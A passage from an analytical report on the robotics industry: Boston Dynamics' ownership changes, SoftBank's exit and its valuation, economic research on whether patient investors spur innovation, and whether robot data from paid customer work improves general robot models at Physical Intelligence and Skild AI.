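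One reason for the difference is that Amazon gained by keeping Kiva's robots from its competitors, while Hyundai hopes to sell shares in Boston Dynamics someday. An analyst told Jung that to get a high valuation, Boston Dynamics would have to show that Atlas can win customers outside the Hyundai group.

Meanwhile, the company earns money from its older products. Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2 pour des performances fiables* (2026) reports that Stretch robots have worked more than 100,000 hours and moved tens of millions of boxes, mostly out of trailers. If they moved at least 20 million boxes in about 100,000 hours, they averaged at least 200 an hour. The new version can move up to 1,000 an hour, depending heavily on how much the boxes weigh and how neatly they are stacked.

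### The executives leave

Playter retired as chief executive in February 2026, and the chief operating officer and chief strategy officer left soon after. The chief technology officer, Aaron Saunders, went to Google DeepMind. Several senior engineers and researchers also left.

Former employees told Jones that the board had pushed the executives out. They said the directors were unhappy that the company's lead over its competitors was shrinking, and wanted working humanoids delivered to Hyundai sooner. A company spokesperson said the changes would give Boston Dynamics a structure that could "mass manufacture robots", and that the company was quickly scaling up capacity as it moved from the prototype Atlas to the production version.

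Nobody disputes that the company was reorganising for mass production, only whether the executives chose to leave. The former employees are anonymous and may be loyal to their old bosses, while companies seldom announce that their boards have lost patience. Saunders could have had an attractive offer in any case, since laboratories such as DeepMind were hiring roboticists. But several top executives left within months, just as the delivery dates approached, which makes pressure from the board quite plausible.

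Boston Dynamics took about eight months to find a permanent successor. The Reuters report *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*, published by KSL, describes the appointment on 7 October of Rohit Prasad, who had been head scientist for Alexa and artificial general intelligence at Amazon. Prasad's background is in AI research, and he has no long record of running factories. Hyundai already has plenty of people who know how to assemble robots, so the choice suggests that the board was at least as worried about Atlas's software as about manufacturing.

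### SoftBank sells its last shares

SoftBank kept 20% of the company in 2021, along with a put option that let it make Hyundai buy its remaining shares on agreed terms if Boston Dynamics hadn't gone public by mid-2026. SoftBank used the option that summer. By then its stake had shrunk to 9.65% because Hyundai's side kept paying for new shares. If SoftBank bought none of them, the total number of shares must have slightly more than doubled in five years.

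Hyundai hasn't disclosed what it paid, and published figures differ.

| Source | Price of SoftBank's stake |
|---|---|
| Jung, June 2026 | About $300M (460bn won) |
| Maeil Business Newspaper, through Reuters, June | $325M |
| Nam, July | About 500bn won |
| Reuters, September | About 500bn won ($371.5M) |

The last two figures are the same amount in won. At July's exchange rate, 500 billion won was only about $337 million, so part of the gap comes from the currency. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* that Chung would pay 120 billion won for a quarter of SoftBank's shares. At that price, the whole stake would cost about 480 billion won, or $322 million, which is close to the newspaper's $325 million.

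At that price, the whole company is worth about 5 trillion won, roughly a sixth of Lee's estimate of its market value, around 30 trillion. Digital Today's *Hyundai Motor Group to buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics* reports that the low price is thought to reflect terms fixed in 2021.

The 30 trillion won valuation may be far too high. Bizhankook shows how one can arrive at it. Glovis put 89.1 billion won into Boston Dynamics in 2025 and its stake rose by 0.3 percentage points, so at that rate 100% would cost about 30 trillion won. But most of that money only kept Glovis's stake from shrinking as the rest of the group also bought new shares. If SoftBank had bought its portion of the new shares, Glovis's stake wouldn't have risen at all, and the same method would give an infinite value.

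A better estimate uses everyone's shares. Glovis holds about an eighth of the Hyundai side's stake. If that whole side invested in the same proportion, it paid in about 713 billion won, and SoftBank's stake fell from 12.4% to 10%. The new shares would then make up about 19% of the company, valuing it at 3.7 trillion won. This isn't a market price either, because the Hyundai companies were buying from a company they controlled. But it suggests that SoftBank did reasonably well to get a price based on a 5 trillion won valuation.

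Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, reports that investors took SoftBank's sale of its shares as a sign that no listing was near, since SoftBank would otherwise have kept them. But according to Jung, if SoftBank had let its option lapse, Hyundai's side would have had 30 days to force it to sell. SoftBank may therefore have had little chance of keeping the shares, whatever it thought about a listing.

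SoftBank received at most about $1.2 billion in total for its shares in Boston Dynamics. It had bought the company for about $165 million and covered its losses for four years.

### The listing that keeps moving away

With SoftBank gone, no outside shareholder can press for a listing. In September 2026 a senior Hyundai executive told Reuters that a listing in 2027 "won't be easy" because Boston Dynamics was still losing money and had not yet deployed Atlas in large numbers. An analyst at Meritz Securities thought 2029 or 2030 more likely, and Lee reported that the market expected a listing in about 2028. Hyundai says it has never set a date.

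Chung was personally due to hold 25% of Boston Dynamics after buying his part of SoftBank's shares. Daum's *Inside Hyundai’s calculated silence on Boston Dynamics* quotes an observer who says investors have long seen a listing as near-certain because it could help finance the succession at Hyundai. Chung would gain from a high share price, so he has reason to wait until Atlas has proved itself, but also to want that proof soon.

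Boston Dynamics is not publicly listed, but its progress already affects the share price of its largest backer, Hyundai Motor. Hyundai Motor's shares more than doubled after the production version of Atlas appeared in January, then lost much of that gain. Reuters attributed the fall to a lack of news about the robotics strategy.

Forecasts of Boston Dynamics' value assume that nearly everything goes right. IBK Securities bases its valuation of 141 trillion won on expected 2030 revenue of almost 11 trillion won, about 72 times the 2025 figure. That revenue would come from sales of 65,000 robots of all three kinds.

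### How much the owners changed

Boston Dynamics says on its website that all its corporate owners tried to steer it towards products, so its history can't show what would have happened under an owner that only wanted research. The owners also chose the company for what it was already doing. SoftBank bought it after it had developed SpotMini, and Hyundai bought it after 400 Spots were in use. A buyer who wants products and chooses a company that is about to have some will see them appear even if it does nothing.

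The robots' dates point the same way.

| Product | Starting point | Commercial version |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | SpotMini, 2016, under Google | 2020, under SoftBank |
| Stretch | Handle, 2017, under Google | On sale from 2022, under Hyundai |
| Atlas | First Atlas, 2013, for DARPA | Production version, 2026, under Hyundai |

Each robot began under one funder and reached customers under another. Google paid for the early work on Spot and Stretch but got nothing from their sale. Judging the owners by what went on sale while they owned the company would understate Google's contribution and credit Hyundai with a humanoid that goes back to a DARPA contest.

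The technology also improved regardless of who owned the company. Batteries and electric motors became good enough to replace noisy hydraulics, and engineers now train robots by trial and error in simulation instead of writing each movement by hand. In 2014, Boston Dynamics could not have built a reliable factory humanoid under any owner.

Competition probably matters even more for Atlas. When Perry said in 2020 that there were no plans to sell it, factories had few other humanoids to consider. Tesla announced its Optimus robot the next year, and Figure, Apptronik and Agility soon had humanoids aimed at factories and warehouses. These companies had quite different kinds of funders, but they all turned to industrial humanoids at around the same time. An independent Boston Dynamics would have been under pressure to follow, and the former employees say the board was worried about competitors.

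Some changes do seem to come from the owners. Google ended the military work, although nothing about the technology required it. SoftBank is unlikely to have chosen the parts racks of a car plant in Georgia as Atlas's first workplace. The goal of 30,000 robots a year also makes most sense for an owner that builds millions of cars and can put the robots in its own plants. So the owners appear to have had more influence over where the robots would work, and how soon, than over whether the company would sell any.

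Hyundai has accepted Boston Dynamics' largest published losses and has also set the company's firmest delivery dates. Rosenberg objected to a ten-year wait when the cost was about $50 million a year. Hyundai spends several times as much and wants Atlas working in Georgia seven years after buying the company. The large spending may be a reason for the firm dates, since a robot factory has to open when the parts and the first customer are ready, and an idle one costs money every month, while a small laboratory loses fairly little money by missing a date.

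Research has continued under this schedule. In November 2026, Atlas did a spinning jump on wheels instead of feet, and the company said this version was purely experimental and would never be sold, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026). But a week later, Edaily's *현대차그룹, 상용로봇 중심 재편 완료…아틀라스 첫 반도체 고객 맞았다* (2026) reported that Hyundai had finished reorganising its robotics business around commercial machines and had sold its stake in a separate research institute that Raibert founded.

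## Whether patient investors produce more innovation

Each owner of Boston Dynamics chose the company partly for work it was already doing, so its history can't show whether patient money leads to better robots. Economists have compared thousands of startups to answer this question, but they face a similar problem. If companies with patient investors file more patents, the investors may have picked more inventive companies (selection) or changed what the companies did afterward (influence). Choosing a patient investor helps a founder develop better technology only through influence.

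### Why a good contract may forgive early failure

The main theoretical argument for patience comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011), which models an investor who pays a founder over two periods. In each period, the founder can use a familiar method, try a new one, or make little effort. The investor sees whether the work succeeds or fails, but not which option the founder chose.

Suppose the familiar method works half the time. The new method has only a 40% chance at first, but one success is good evidence that the idea is sound and raises its chance of working again to 90%. A founder who tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds and returns to the familiar one if it fails can expect 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.06 successes over two periods, compared with 1.0 from using the familiar method twice. The investor should therefore want the founder to explore, even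 though the first period will probably go worse. The advantage would be larger with more periods in which to use a discovery.

The investor can pay only for results, so it matters which results an explorer is more likely to produce.

| Result | Familiar method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first period | 50% | 40% |
| Failure in the first period | 50% | 60% |
| Success in both periods | 25% | 36% |

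Manso's best contract pays no bonus for first-period success, because one would push the founder towards the familiar method. The contract pays well for two successes in a row, which explorers achieve more often. It also pays for a late success after an early failure, because a founder who had already failed would otherwise have no reason to keep working. A founder who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

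In some cases the contract even pays the founder for failing early. This can make sense when the familiar method rarely fails, because a failure is then a strong sign that the founder tried something new. The investor also has to offer a large reward for two successes, or the founder could do nothing and collect the payment for failing.

This depends on the investor committing to both periods at the start. An investor who can promise pay for only one period at a time has to reward early success, which makes exploration more expensive to encourage. If the familiar method is easy enough by comparison, no series of short contracts will get the founder to explore. A startup that raises money every eighteen months faces a similar problem. Its founders own shares, which reward late success, but they have little protection if the first attempt fails.

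In Manso's model, the founder drops a new method after one failure, so the investor is patient with the founder rather than the idea. This result is narrower than the advice that investors should tolerate failure, and it doesn't justify funding the same robot through ten years of disappointing results. Manso also finds that a threat to cut off funding makes founders cling to familiar methods but discourages idleness, and either effect can be larger.

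He cites a laboratory experiment in which pay that did not penalize early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation. The experimenters set the pay, so selection is much less of a concern than in the company studies. But a laboratory task is very different from years of building robots.

### Investors who wait longer before giving up

In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) measured investors' patience, or tolerance for failure, by how long each venture firm had kept investing in companies that eventually failed. Among venture-backed companies that had listed on the stock market, those with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, and tolerance mattered most for companies with a high risk of failure.

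The measure uses only an investor's failed companies, so an investor doesn't look patient just for holding on to a winner. The result could still reflect selection, because a founder with a slow, ambitious project has good reason to look for a tolerant investor. Tian and Wang tested for this and concluded that it doesn't explain their result.

Another weakness is that the sample contains only companies that went public. Suppose an investor waits two extra years on each of ten hopeless companies and also has one inventive success. The success appears in the sample with its patents, while the twenty wasted years appear only as evidence of the investor's tolerance. The study can therefore suggest that patience helps successful companies invent more, but it can't show whether that gain outweighs the losses from waiting on companies that fail.

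### Corporate investors and venture funds

*Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) gives a more favourable picture of corporate investors than an earlier section, which described industrial backers that gave up on robotics companies after a few years. The sample was 2,129 American companies that had venture funding and went public between 1980 and 2004, of which 462 had at least one corporate investor.

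In the three years before listing, companies with a corporate investor filed about 27% more patents than companies with only independent venture funds, and later patents cited theirs about 18% more often. In the four years from the listing, the gaps were 45% for patents and 13% for citations. These figures allow for differences in size, industry, research spending and several other factors.

These companies' inventiveness came with larger losses. In the year of listing they lost an average of $2.41 for each dollar of sales, while companies of similar size in the same industry lost $0.94. The more inventive companies also spent more on research. Five years later the losses were $1.04 and $0.84, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Supporters of patient investment would predict roughly this pattern, although the companies were still losing money after five years.

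To estimate how much of the difference in patents is due to selection, Chemmanur and colleagues matched each company that had a corporate investor with three similar companies from the same industry and listing year. On a logarithmic scale, matching removed about 60% of the raw gap in patents before listing and about half of the gap afterwards, so at least about half of the raw difference came from the kind of company involved. Differences that don't appear in company accounts, such as the founders' ambition, could explain some of the rest. They also had to match companies on their accounts in the listing year, when investors had already had years to influence them.

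Their best test follows companies from their first funding round, including those that never went public. In the first year, patent output grew at about the same rate whoever the investor was. By the fifth year, it had grown about 7.5% more at companies whose first round came from a corporation. Among companies that later went public, the difference was about 5%, far below the gaps of 27% and 45% in the simpler comparison. Companies that investors eventually wrote off showed no reliable difference.

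This test compares each company with its own past, so companies that were always more inventive don't distort the result. But corporations may be good at spotting startups that are about to become more inventive, and Chemmanur and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Many of the companies also had little past to compare. Among those that later went public, half of the corporate-backed ones were no more than a year old when they first raised venture money.

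The researchers think patience is one reason for the difference. Using Tian and Wang's measure, they found that corporate investors stayed with failing companies for an average of 2.62 years, compared with 2.46 years for venture funds. The gap is two months, or about four after adjusting for the investors' experience and other characteristics. That is short compared with the nine years Aescape spent developing a massage table. The gap may still be a sign that corporate investors are more relaxed in general, but it is weak support for the idea that corporations can wait out a long research project.

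Knowledge of the startup's field seems to matter more. Before going public, companies in the same industry as their corporate investor had 44% more patents than companies backed only by venture funds. For companies in a different industry from the investor, the difference was 15%, which could be chance. A carmaker and a robot maker would probably count as being in different industries, so a deal like Hyundai's would fall into the weaker group. The effect was concentrated in medicine and chemicals and in computers and electrical equipment, and didn't appear in software or the remaining industries. A robotics company could belong to any of these groups, depending on whether it makes surgical systems, sensors, control software or gearboxes.

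### When corporations start and stop investing

Chemmanur and colleagues count an almost unlimited life among the advantages of corporate venture funds, but the funds may not last that long in practice. In *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, Ma (2020) found that companies open venture units after their own innovation gets worse and close them when it recovers. The units choose startups that work on similar technology but know things the parent company doesn't.

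The parent's interest can therefore last only as long as its own engineers are struggling. A carmaker whose laboratory has fallen behind might invest in robotics startups, then stop funding them when the laboratory catches up, even if the startups have done nothing wrong. A venture fund's ten-year limit is at least in the contract, so founders know about it in advance.

Ma's findings are about the corporations, so they can't show directly what happened to the startups' technology. But they make it more likely that selection explains part of the difference in patents, because a company that has run short of ideas and is looking for outside knowledge will try to pick inventive startups.

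More invention doesn't always benefit the startup, either. *Dumb Money or Smart Money*, a meta-analysis of research on corporate venture capital, found that startups get significantly less value from these deals than the corporations do.

### Venture funds with more years left

Venture fund managers have less time to wait for returns as their fund gets older. Barrot (2014), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, used this to study the effect of investors' time horizon. He compared funds of different ages and also compared each fund with itself at different ages. The second comparison largely removes differences in managers' skill and taste.

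Funds with more years left chose younger companies at an earlier stage. Those companies then increased their patent stock significantly more than the companies that older funds chose. The 2017 version of *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* reports that the effect was stronger among experienced venture firms, which spread their investments over more funds. Such a firm can put a young robotics company into its newest fund and use an older fund for a company that is nearly ready to be sold.

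Barrot's design gives good evidence that a fund's deadline changes which companies it chooses, but much weaker evidence that a long deadline makes a particular company more inventive. The younger companies might have added patents just as quickly with money from an older fund. Selection still matters for the industry, because young companies need outside funding. Barrot found that venture money goes to more mature companies in periods when the average fund has less time left. If many funds are near their end at the same time, a robotics company with a ten-year plan may struggle to raise money even if investors like the plan.

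### The cost of being patient

In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (2013), the economists Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf question whether investors who tolerate failure are good for the most ambitious projects. They accept that this tolerance may encourage founders to innovate. But an investor who promises to keep funding a project after a failure gives up the right to stop, and that right is most valuable when failure is likely.

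In an invented example, building a prototype costs $10 million and turning it into a product costs another $40 million. If the prototype fails and the investor pays for the second stage anyway, the company ends up worth $20 million.

| | Ambitious robot | Safer robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the prototype works | 20% | 70% |
| Value of the company if it works | $150M | $80M |
| Average profit if the investor can stop | $12M | $18M |
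| Average profit if the investor must continue | −$4M | $12M |

An investor who can stop after the prototype will fund either robot, but one who has promised to continue will fund only the safer robot. The promise costs the investor $16 million on the ambitious robot and $6 million on the safer one, because the investor is much more likely to end up paying for a failure with the ambitious robot.

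Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that competition among investors can make this worse. Because founders prefer investors who tolerate failure, all investors may offer tolerance to attract them, leaving nobody to fund the most radical projects. The founder of the ambitious robot would be better off with an investor who has little tolerance for failure than with no investor.

This doesn't contradict Manso, who studies how founders behave once they have funding. Tolerance for failure may lead funded founders to take more risks, while investors' right to stop funding gets riskier founders funded in the first place. For example, Physical Intelligence's first investors had eight months to look at the results before the company raised nearly six times as much. Many of them might have refused to promise both sums at the start.

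### What patents leave out

These studies measure innovation mainly by counting patents and the later patents that cite them. Patent counts are a reasonable guide to invention in medicine, where a company usually has to protect a new drug, but a poorer one in robotics, where a lot of valuable work is never patented. Willow Garage and Physical Intelligence released some of their best work for free, and a company that depends on its recordings of robots at work has no reason to publish them.

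Even among startups that later went public, 40% had filed no patents in the three years after their first funding, in a sample that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf assembled. An investor can also affect how often a company files for patents without affecting how much it invents. For example, a large corporation that invests in a startup may encourage it to use the corporation's patent lawyers.

Counting citations is meant to correct for this, because other inventors seldom cite a useless patent. When Chemmanur and colleagues compared matched companies after they went public, those with corporate investors still had more patents, but in nearly every version of the test those patents received about as many citations as the other companies' patents. Neither patent counts nor citations show whether a robot can work a full shift without help, which is what matters in a factory.

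The samples also contain few robotics companies. Of the 12,285 startups Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied, only 309 (about 2.5%) made industrial goods and materials. Some robot makers may be among the 1,232 in computer hardware and electronics, but the study doesn't count them separately. Software startups, the largest group, can reach customers with far less money than a robot maker needs. The Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf sample and the main one in Chemmanur and colleagues both end in 2004, before Boston Dynamics or Willow Garage had sold a robot.

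### What the boom study suggests about 2026

Robotics funding is rising so quickly that the state of the market may matter as much as any one investor's patience. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) studied American startups that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2004, and followed them to the end of 2010. They compared quarters in which many startups got their first funding with quarters in which fewer did.

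| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Startups that listed | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376M | $200M |
| Patents in the three years after first funding (listed companies) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent (listed companies) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Startups funded in booms failed more often, but the successful ones were larger, which carelessness among investors would not by itself explain. If every startup that didn't list is counted as worth nothing, the average startup from a busy quarter was worth about $38 million at listing, compared with $26 million for one from a quiet quarter. This comparison is crude, partly because some of those companies listed at the very high prices of the dot-com years. But the pattern remained when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared companies that listed in the same year.

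They then tested whether this happens because inexperienced investors rush in during booms and fund bad companies while experts fund good ones. They compared each investor's choices in busy and quiet periods, and found that the same investors made riskier choices in busy ones. The larger successes came mainly from investors who had made at least five investments in the previous two years. Less experienced investors had more failures in busy periods, but their successes were not clearly more valuable.

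A boom might also begin because risky new technologies have appeared, in which case the money follows the ideas. To account for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money raised about two years earlier by buyout funds, which buy mature companies. Pension funds often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so a good year for buyout funds tends to bring more money to venture funds too, whatever startups are doing. The pattern held when they used only the variation in venture funding linked to buyout fundraising, and the effect on value at listing roughly doubled. Something else, such as cheap credit, could affect both buyout funds and startups, but the two-year gap makes this less likely.

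The study's evidence is strongest on how investors chose companies. In busy quarters, they picked younger companies and shared the risk with slightly fewer other investors. They may also have let companies take more risks after investing, but the data can't separate this from the effect of choosing different companies.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Financing Risk and Innovation* offers a theory of why easy money encourages experiments. A startup can run out of money even when its work is going well, if investors as a group lose interest. This risk is greatest for experimental companies, which need several more rounds before they can support themselves. In a boom, investors expect others to provide the next round, so they are more willing to pay for the first experiment.

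For robotics, this suggests that some of the money in 2026 is funding ideas that investors would have refused in 2023, and that a larger share of the companies will fail, so a wave of failures in 2030 wouldn't prove that the investors were foolish. By the study's estimates, when the number of startups getting their first funding in a quarter doubles, the failure rate rises by nine or ten percentage points, and the companies that go public are worth about 16% more. Leaving out the startups first funded in 1998 to 2000 cuts the increase in failures to about four points but hardly changes the gain in value.

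However, the study measures a boom by the number of new startups, not the amount invested. The robotics boom has mostly been a rise in investment, and most of that money has gone into a few very large rounds. A billion dollars for one robot foundation model pays for one large experiment, but a hundred startups with $10 million each would probably try more different things. If the companies raising the largest rounds have similar plans, the boom may produce less variety than the study suggests.

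Robots also take longer to develop than most of the products in the sample. The companies that went public did so at about six years old on average. A robotics company that raises its first money in 2026 and needs ten years will have to raise more under several different market conditions, some of them probably worse than today's. Barrot found that a fund's remaining life has less effect on its choices in hot markets, presumably because managers expect to find a buyer quickly. If the market cools in 2028, a fund that started in 2021 will have about three years left, and its managers will care about that deadline again, even if they were sincere in 2026 when they told a founder to take all the time the research needed.

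## Whether paid work makes robots more capable in general

How much an impatient investor harms a robotics company depends partly on whether the data its robots record at customers' sites improves a general model. If it does, early sales fund the research and provide data for it. If the data only makes the robots better at the customer's task, sales and research compete for the same engineers and money. Physical Intelligence and Skild AI both count on data from working robots, but they disagree about whether to seek customers now to get it.

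### From a robot's shift to a new model

Physical Intelligence has given one of the fullest public accounts of how a data flywheel works. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had robots make espresso, fold laundry and build cardboard boxes, then retrained the model on the robots' own attempts. The box robot worked in a factory that used its boxes for packaging.

The robot has two arms with grippers. It receives new joint commands fifty times a second, and the software stores them alongside pictures from three cameras and the positions of the joints. After each attempt, a person judges whether the box came out right. During some attempts, a skilled operator also watches and takes over the controls when the robot is about to make a serious mistake. The record then includes an example of how to recover.

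A second model learns from these records to estimate how long the robot still needs to finish, and counts a failed attempt as a very long time. Suppose the estimate for a box is 60 seconds, and one second later it is 57. The estimate fell by three seconds instead of one, so that second's movement put the robot two seconds ahead, and the software marks it as good. If the robot bends the cardboard and the estimate jumps to 90 seconds, the software marks the movement as bad. Engineers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own movements count as good, while human corrections always count as good.

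The engineers then retrain the robot's model on all the data, including the failures, with each movement's mark attached. When the robot goes back to work, the software always prompts the model for "good" movements, and the model produces the kind that carried that mark. The next round of attempts supplies more data and tests the new model, which can be worse than the old one. The first retrained box model finished fewer boxes an hour than the one before it, and only the second round brought a large gain.

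Amin and colleagues start every round from the same general model because they found this helped to avoid drift over repeated rounds. What the robot learns about boxes therefore stays in the box-building copy unless the company adds the recordings to the training data for its next general model. The flywheel thus has a site loop, which improves the customer's robot within a few rounds, and a general loop, which runs through the next large training run. Customers pay for the site loop, but the general loop matters to the dispute over research and sales.

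### Gains on a job the robot already knows

The evidence for the site loop is good. Each model in the table had already trained on human demonstrations of its task, so the gains come from the robot's own attempts and the corrections.

| Task | Data collected | Success rate | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Over 90% | Up 50% |
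| Mixed laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Below 90% | More than doubled |
| Double espresso | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes in a factory | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | About 90% for folding and for labelling | Doubled |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts | 97% | Not given |

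These gains took little data. If every box attempt had used its full ten minutes, the two rounds would have come to 320 hours, while the general model had trained on tens of thousands of hours. The last row was a test of whether the method could remove one specific mistake, which it did. (The main text says nobody corrected the robot in that test, but the appendix lists several hundred corrections.)

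The results are less impressive by factory standards. Ten minutes is a generous limit for one cardboard box, and most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time. Still, the espresso robot ran for 13 hours straight. The laundry robot folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, which shows some ability to move to a new site, though the job was the same.

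Other companies can copy the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to GR00T, Nvidia's model for humanoids, to train robots for shops. A company that leads in the site loop therefore can't rely on the technique to stay ahead. It would need recordings that others don't have, or more customers.

### Moving a skill to another job or another robot

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the general loop. It describes a later Physical Intelligence model trained on human demonstrations, videos of people, web material and recordings of earlier models at work, including those from the π∗0.6 experiments. This one general model roughly matched the separate specialist models for espresso, boxes and laundry, and it finished more boxes and mixed laundry per hour than they did. A version trained without any recordings of robots' own attempts did worse on all of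 these tasks.

So a general model can absorb what specialised copies have learned, and the flywheel depends on this. But the comparison used only tasks that the recordings covered. The researchers did not test whether recordings of box-building help a robot with a job it has never done. Judging by the description, most of the recordings also came from the company's own tests.

Folding skills transferred between robots. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding data mostly on light arms, and none on a pair of heavier UR5e industrial arms. π0.7 folded shirts on the heavy arms in 80% of attempts. It gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas people steering the light arms usually tilted the gripper. Ten experienced operators who had never folded a shirt with the heavy arms succeeded in about 81% of their attempts.

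That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the operators had no practice and would probably improve quickly. They also made only 30 attempts in total, so their true success rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The result still matters commercially because heavy industrial arms are hard to steer by remote control, and a company that can gather data on cheap, light ones would save a lot of money.

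The model could also do some new jobs, such as wiping headphones and scooping rice, without any robot data collected for them. For longer jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person had to talk it through the steps. The researchers then trained another model on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the job alone about as well as with a person's help.

Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. A customer might accept the higher rate with someone standing by, but probably not the lower one. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't be sure which tasks are new, because their data is so large that it may contain similar movements under other names.

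In August 2026, Skild AI released S1, a model that copies a task from one video. *Introducing S1* describes a test of potting a plant, a task missing from the training data. The team recorded one person doing it, and the robot started to do the task on its own 11 minutes after recording began. S1 uses the video much as a chatbot uses an example in a question.

To measure this ability, Skild trained two kinds of model on the same data, in amounts from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. One follows a video and the other follows a written instruction. At 1,000 hours, the written-instruction model did better on familiar tasks, getting 53% of steps right against 43% for the video model. With more data, the video model overtook it. On unseen tasks at 100,000 hours, the scores were the 66% and 9% mentioned earlier. People rescued the robot after each failed step so that graders could score the remaining steps,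 so these figures are weak evidence of how often it would finish a job alone.

Skild also found that the written-instruction model needed about 380 demonstrations to catch up with S1 on a new task. With 2,000 demonstrations, it succeeded 86% of the time, well above S1's rate. At five minutes each, collecting them would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of single shifts. If each step succeeds independently at the 86% rate, the model would complete a ten-step job without help 22% of the time, compared with less than 2% for S1.

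A customer with one fixed job can get better results from a month of data on that job than from one video and a general model, which weakens the idea that a general model and paid work need each other. Skild cites research, co-written by its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, in which models trained from scratch on enough data for one task matched the peak performance of a general model that had trained on the same task. The general model is more useful where jobs change often or where nobody can spend a month collecting data.

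### Where the loop can break

Paid work can easily produce a large volume of data. The thousand robots in Agility's large order, each working one shift a day, would record about two million hours a year, twenty times the largest dataset in Skild's study. But those robots would mostly be moving plastic bins, and the π0.7 experiments suggest that variety matters more than hours. Ai and colleagues trained one version of the model without the fifth of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. On new tasks, the version without the most varied data did much worse, although both had trained on the same amount.

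A fleet that repeats one job probably resembles the random fifth at best. Supporters of early sales can fairly reply that a warehouse has its own variety, such as crushed boxes, poor light and people walking past, which a count of tasks misses. That variety should help with reliability, but it is less clear how it would teach a robot to wipe a table.

The customers who provide the best training data may therefore be poor sources of revenue. An order for a thousand robots to do one job needs little engineering per robot and looks good to investors. Sixty customers with sixty different jobs would produce much better data, but would also bring back the installer problem described earlier. If S1 really can learn a job in minutes, varied work would become cheaper to take on. Skild expects this to add more real-world experience to its training data, but hasn't shown a result from it.

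People still have to check the data, even when the robot's work pays for collecting it. Skild spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collection. If checking costs the same when collection is free, the total cost falls by only a quarter. If the robot's work makes a profit, that could cover the rest. Amin and colleagues also relied on people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and put the objects back for the next try.

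Useful failures also become scarce as a robot improves. Physical Intelligence published a record of a full shift in which an order-packing robot from its partner Ultra worked at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, people stepped in for about 17 minutes in eight hours. Those minutes are probably the most instructive part of the record, but collecting them takes a whole shift. A paying customer also has no reason to let the robot try a different way of packing when the present one works.

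Data ownership can stop the general loop entirely, because the robot company must keep a customer's recordings and use them in a model that other customers rent. A site loop can run on the customer's own data without sharing it. Skild uses customers' recordings in its shared model only where the contract allows. 钛媒体 lists data compliance among the obstacles to selling robot models, and a factory that keeps the model on its own computers may send no data back.

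Differences in hardware matter less than they did a few years ago. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 did very poorly on tasks moved from the large arms to smaller ones, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. Changes in layout can still cause trouble. When Skild rearranged a scene so that the robot had to make half its movements with the other arm, both of its models got worse, though the written-instruction model lost up to three times as much as the video model. Customers' sites differ in this way because each customer builds its workstation around its own walls and conveyors.

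### How much of the data came from paid work

Neither company has said what share of its training data comes from paying customers.

| Model | Sources of training data that the company names | Share from paid work |
|---|---|---|
| π∗0.6 | Demonstrations on many robots, the web, the robot's own attempts, one factory | Undisclosed; no mention of whether the factory paid |
| π0.7 | Demonstrations in laboratories and homes, model tests, public datasets, videos of people, the web | Undisclosed; no customers named |
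| S1 | Remote steering, handheld grippers, videos of people, simulation | Undisclosed; customers not listed as a source |

Customers may still have contributed to the results above. Nvidia describes customer data as one input to Skild's general model, and Weave and Ultra gave Physical Intelligence their recordings. But given the table, nobody outside the companies can credit those results to paid work, because the tests of new skills would look the same if every hour of data had come from hired operators.

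### The closest experiment so far

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence and its partners Weave and Ultra published a comparison that isolates the effect of data from working sites. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.6 model with and without Weave's laundry recordings, then trained both versions further for the job. On a full load of laundry, the version first trained with the recordings repeatedly missed the cloth 42% less often and needed half as many human interventions. Ultra ran the same comparison with its own recordings, and the version trained with them packed more items an hour.

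This is useful evidence that recordings from a working site can improve a model when they go into its general training, not only when engineers adapt a copy afterwards. But Weave tested the model on folding and Ultra on packing, the jobs their own data came from. Neither tested whether Weave's laundry data helped Ultra's robots, or whether it helped a laundry company that had contributed no data. Weave doesn't say how many loads it measured, and both partners reported their own results.

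### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would compare three versions of the same model. The first would train without data from customers' sites, and the second would add that data. The third would instead add the same number of hours recorded by the company's own operators, on tasks chosen for variety. Without the third version, an improvement in the second might only show that more data helps.

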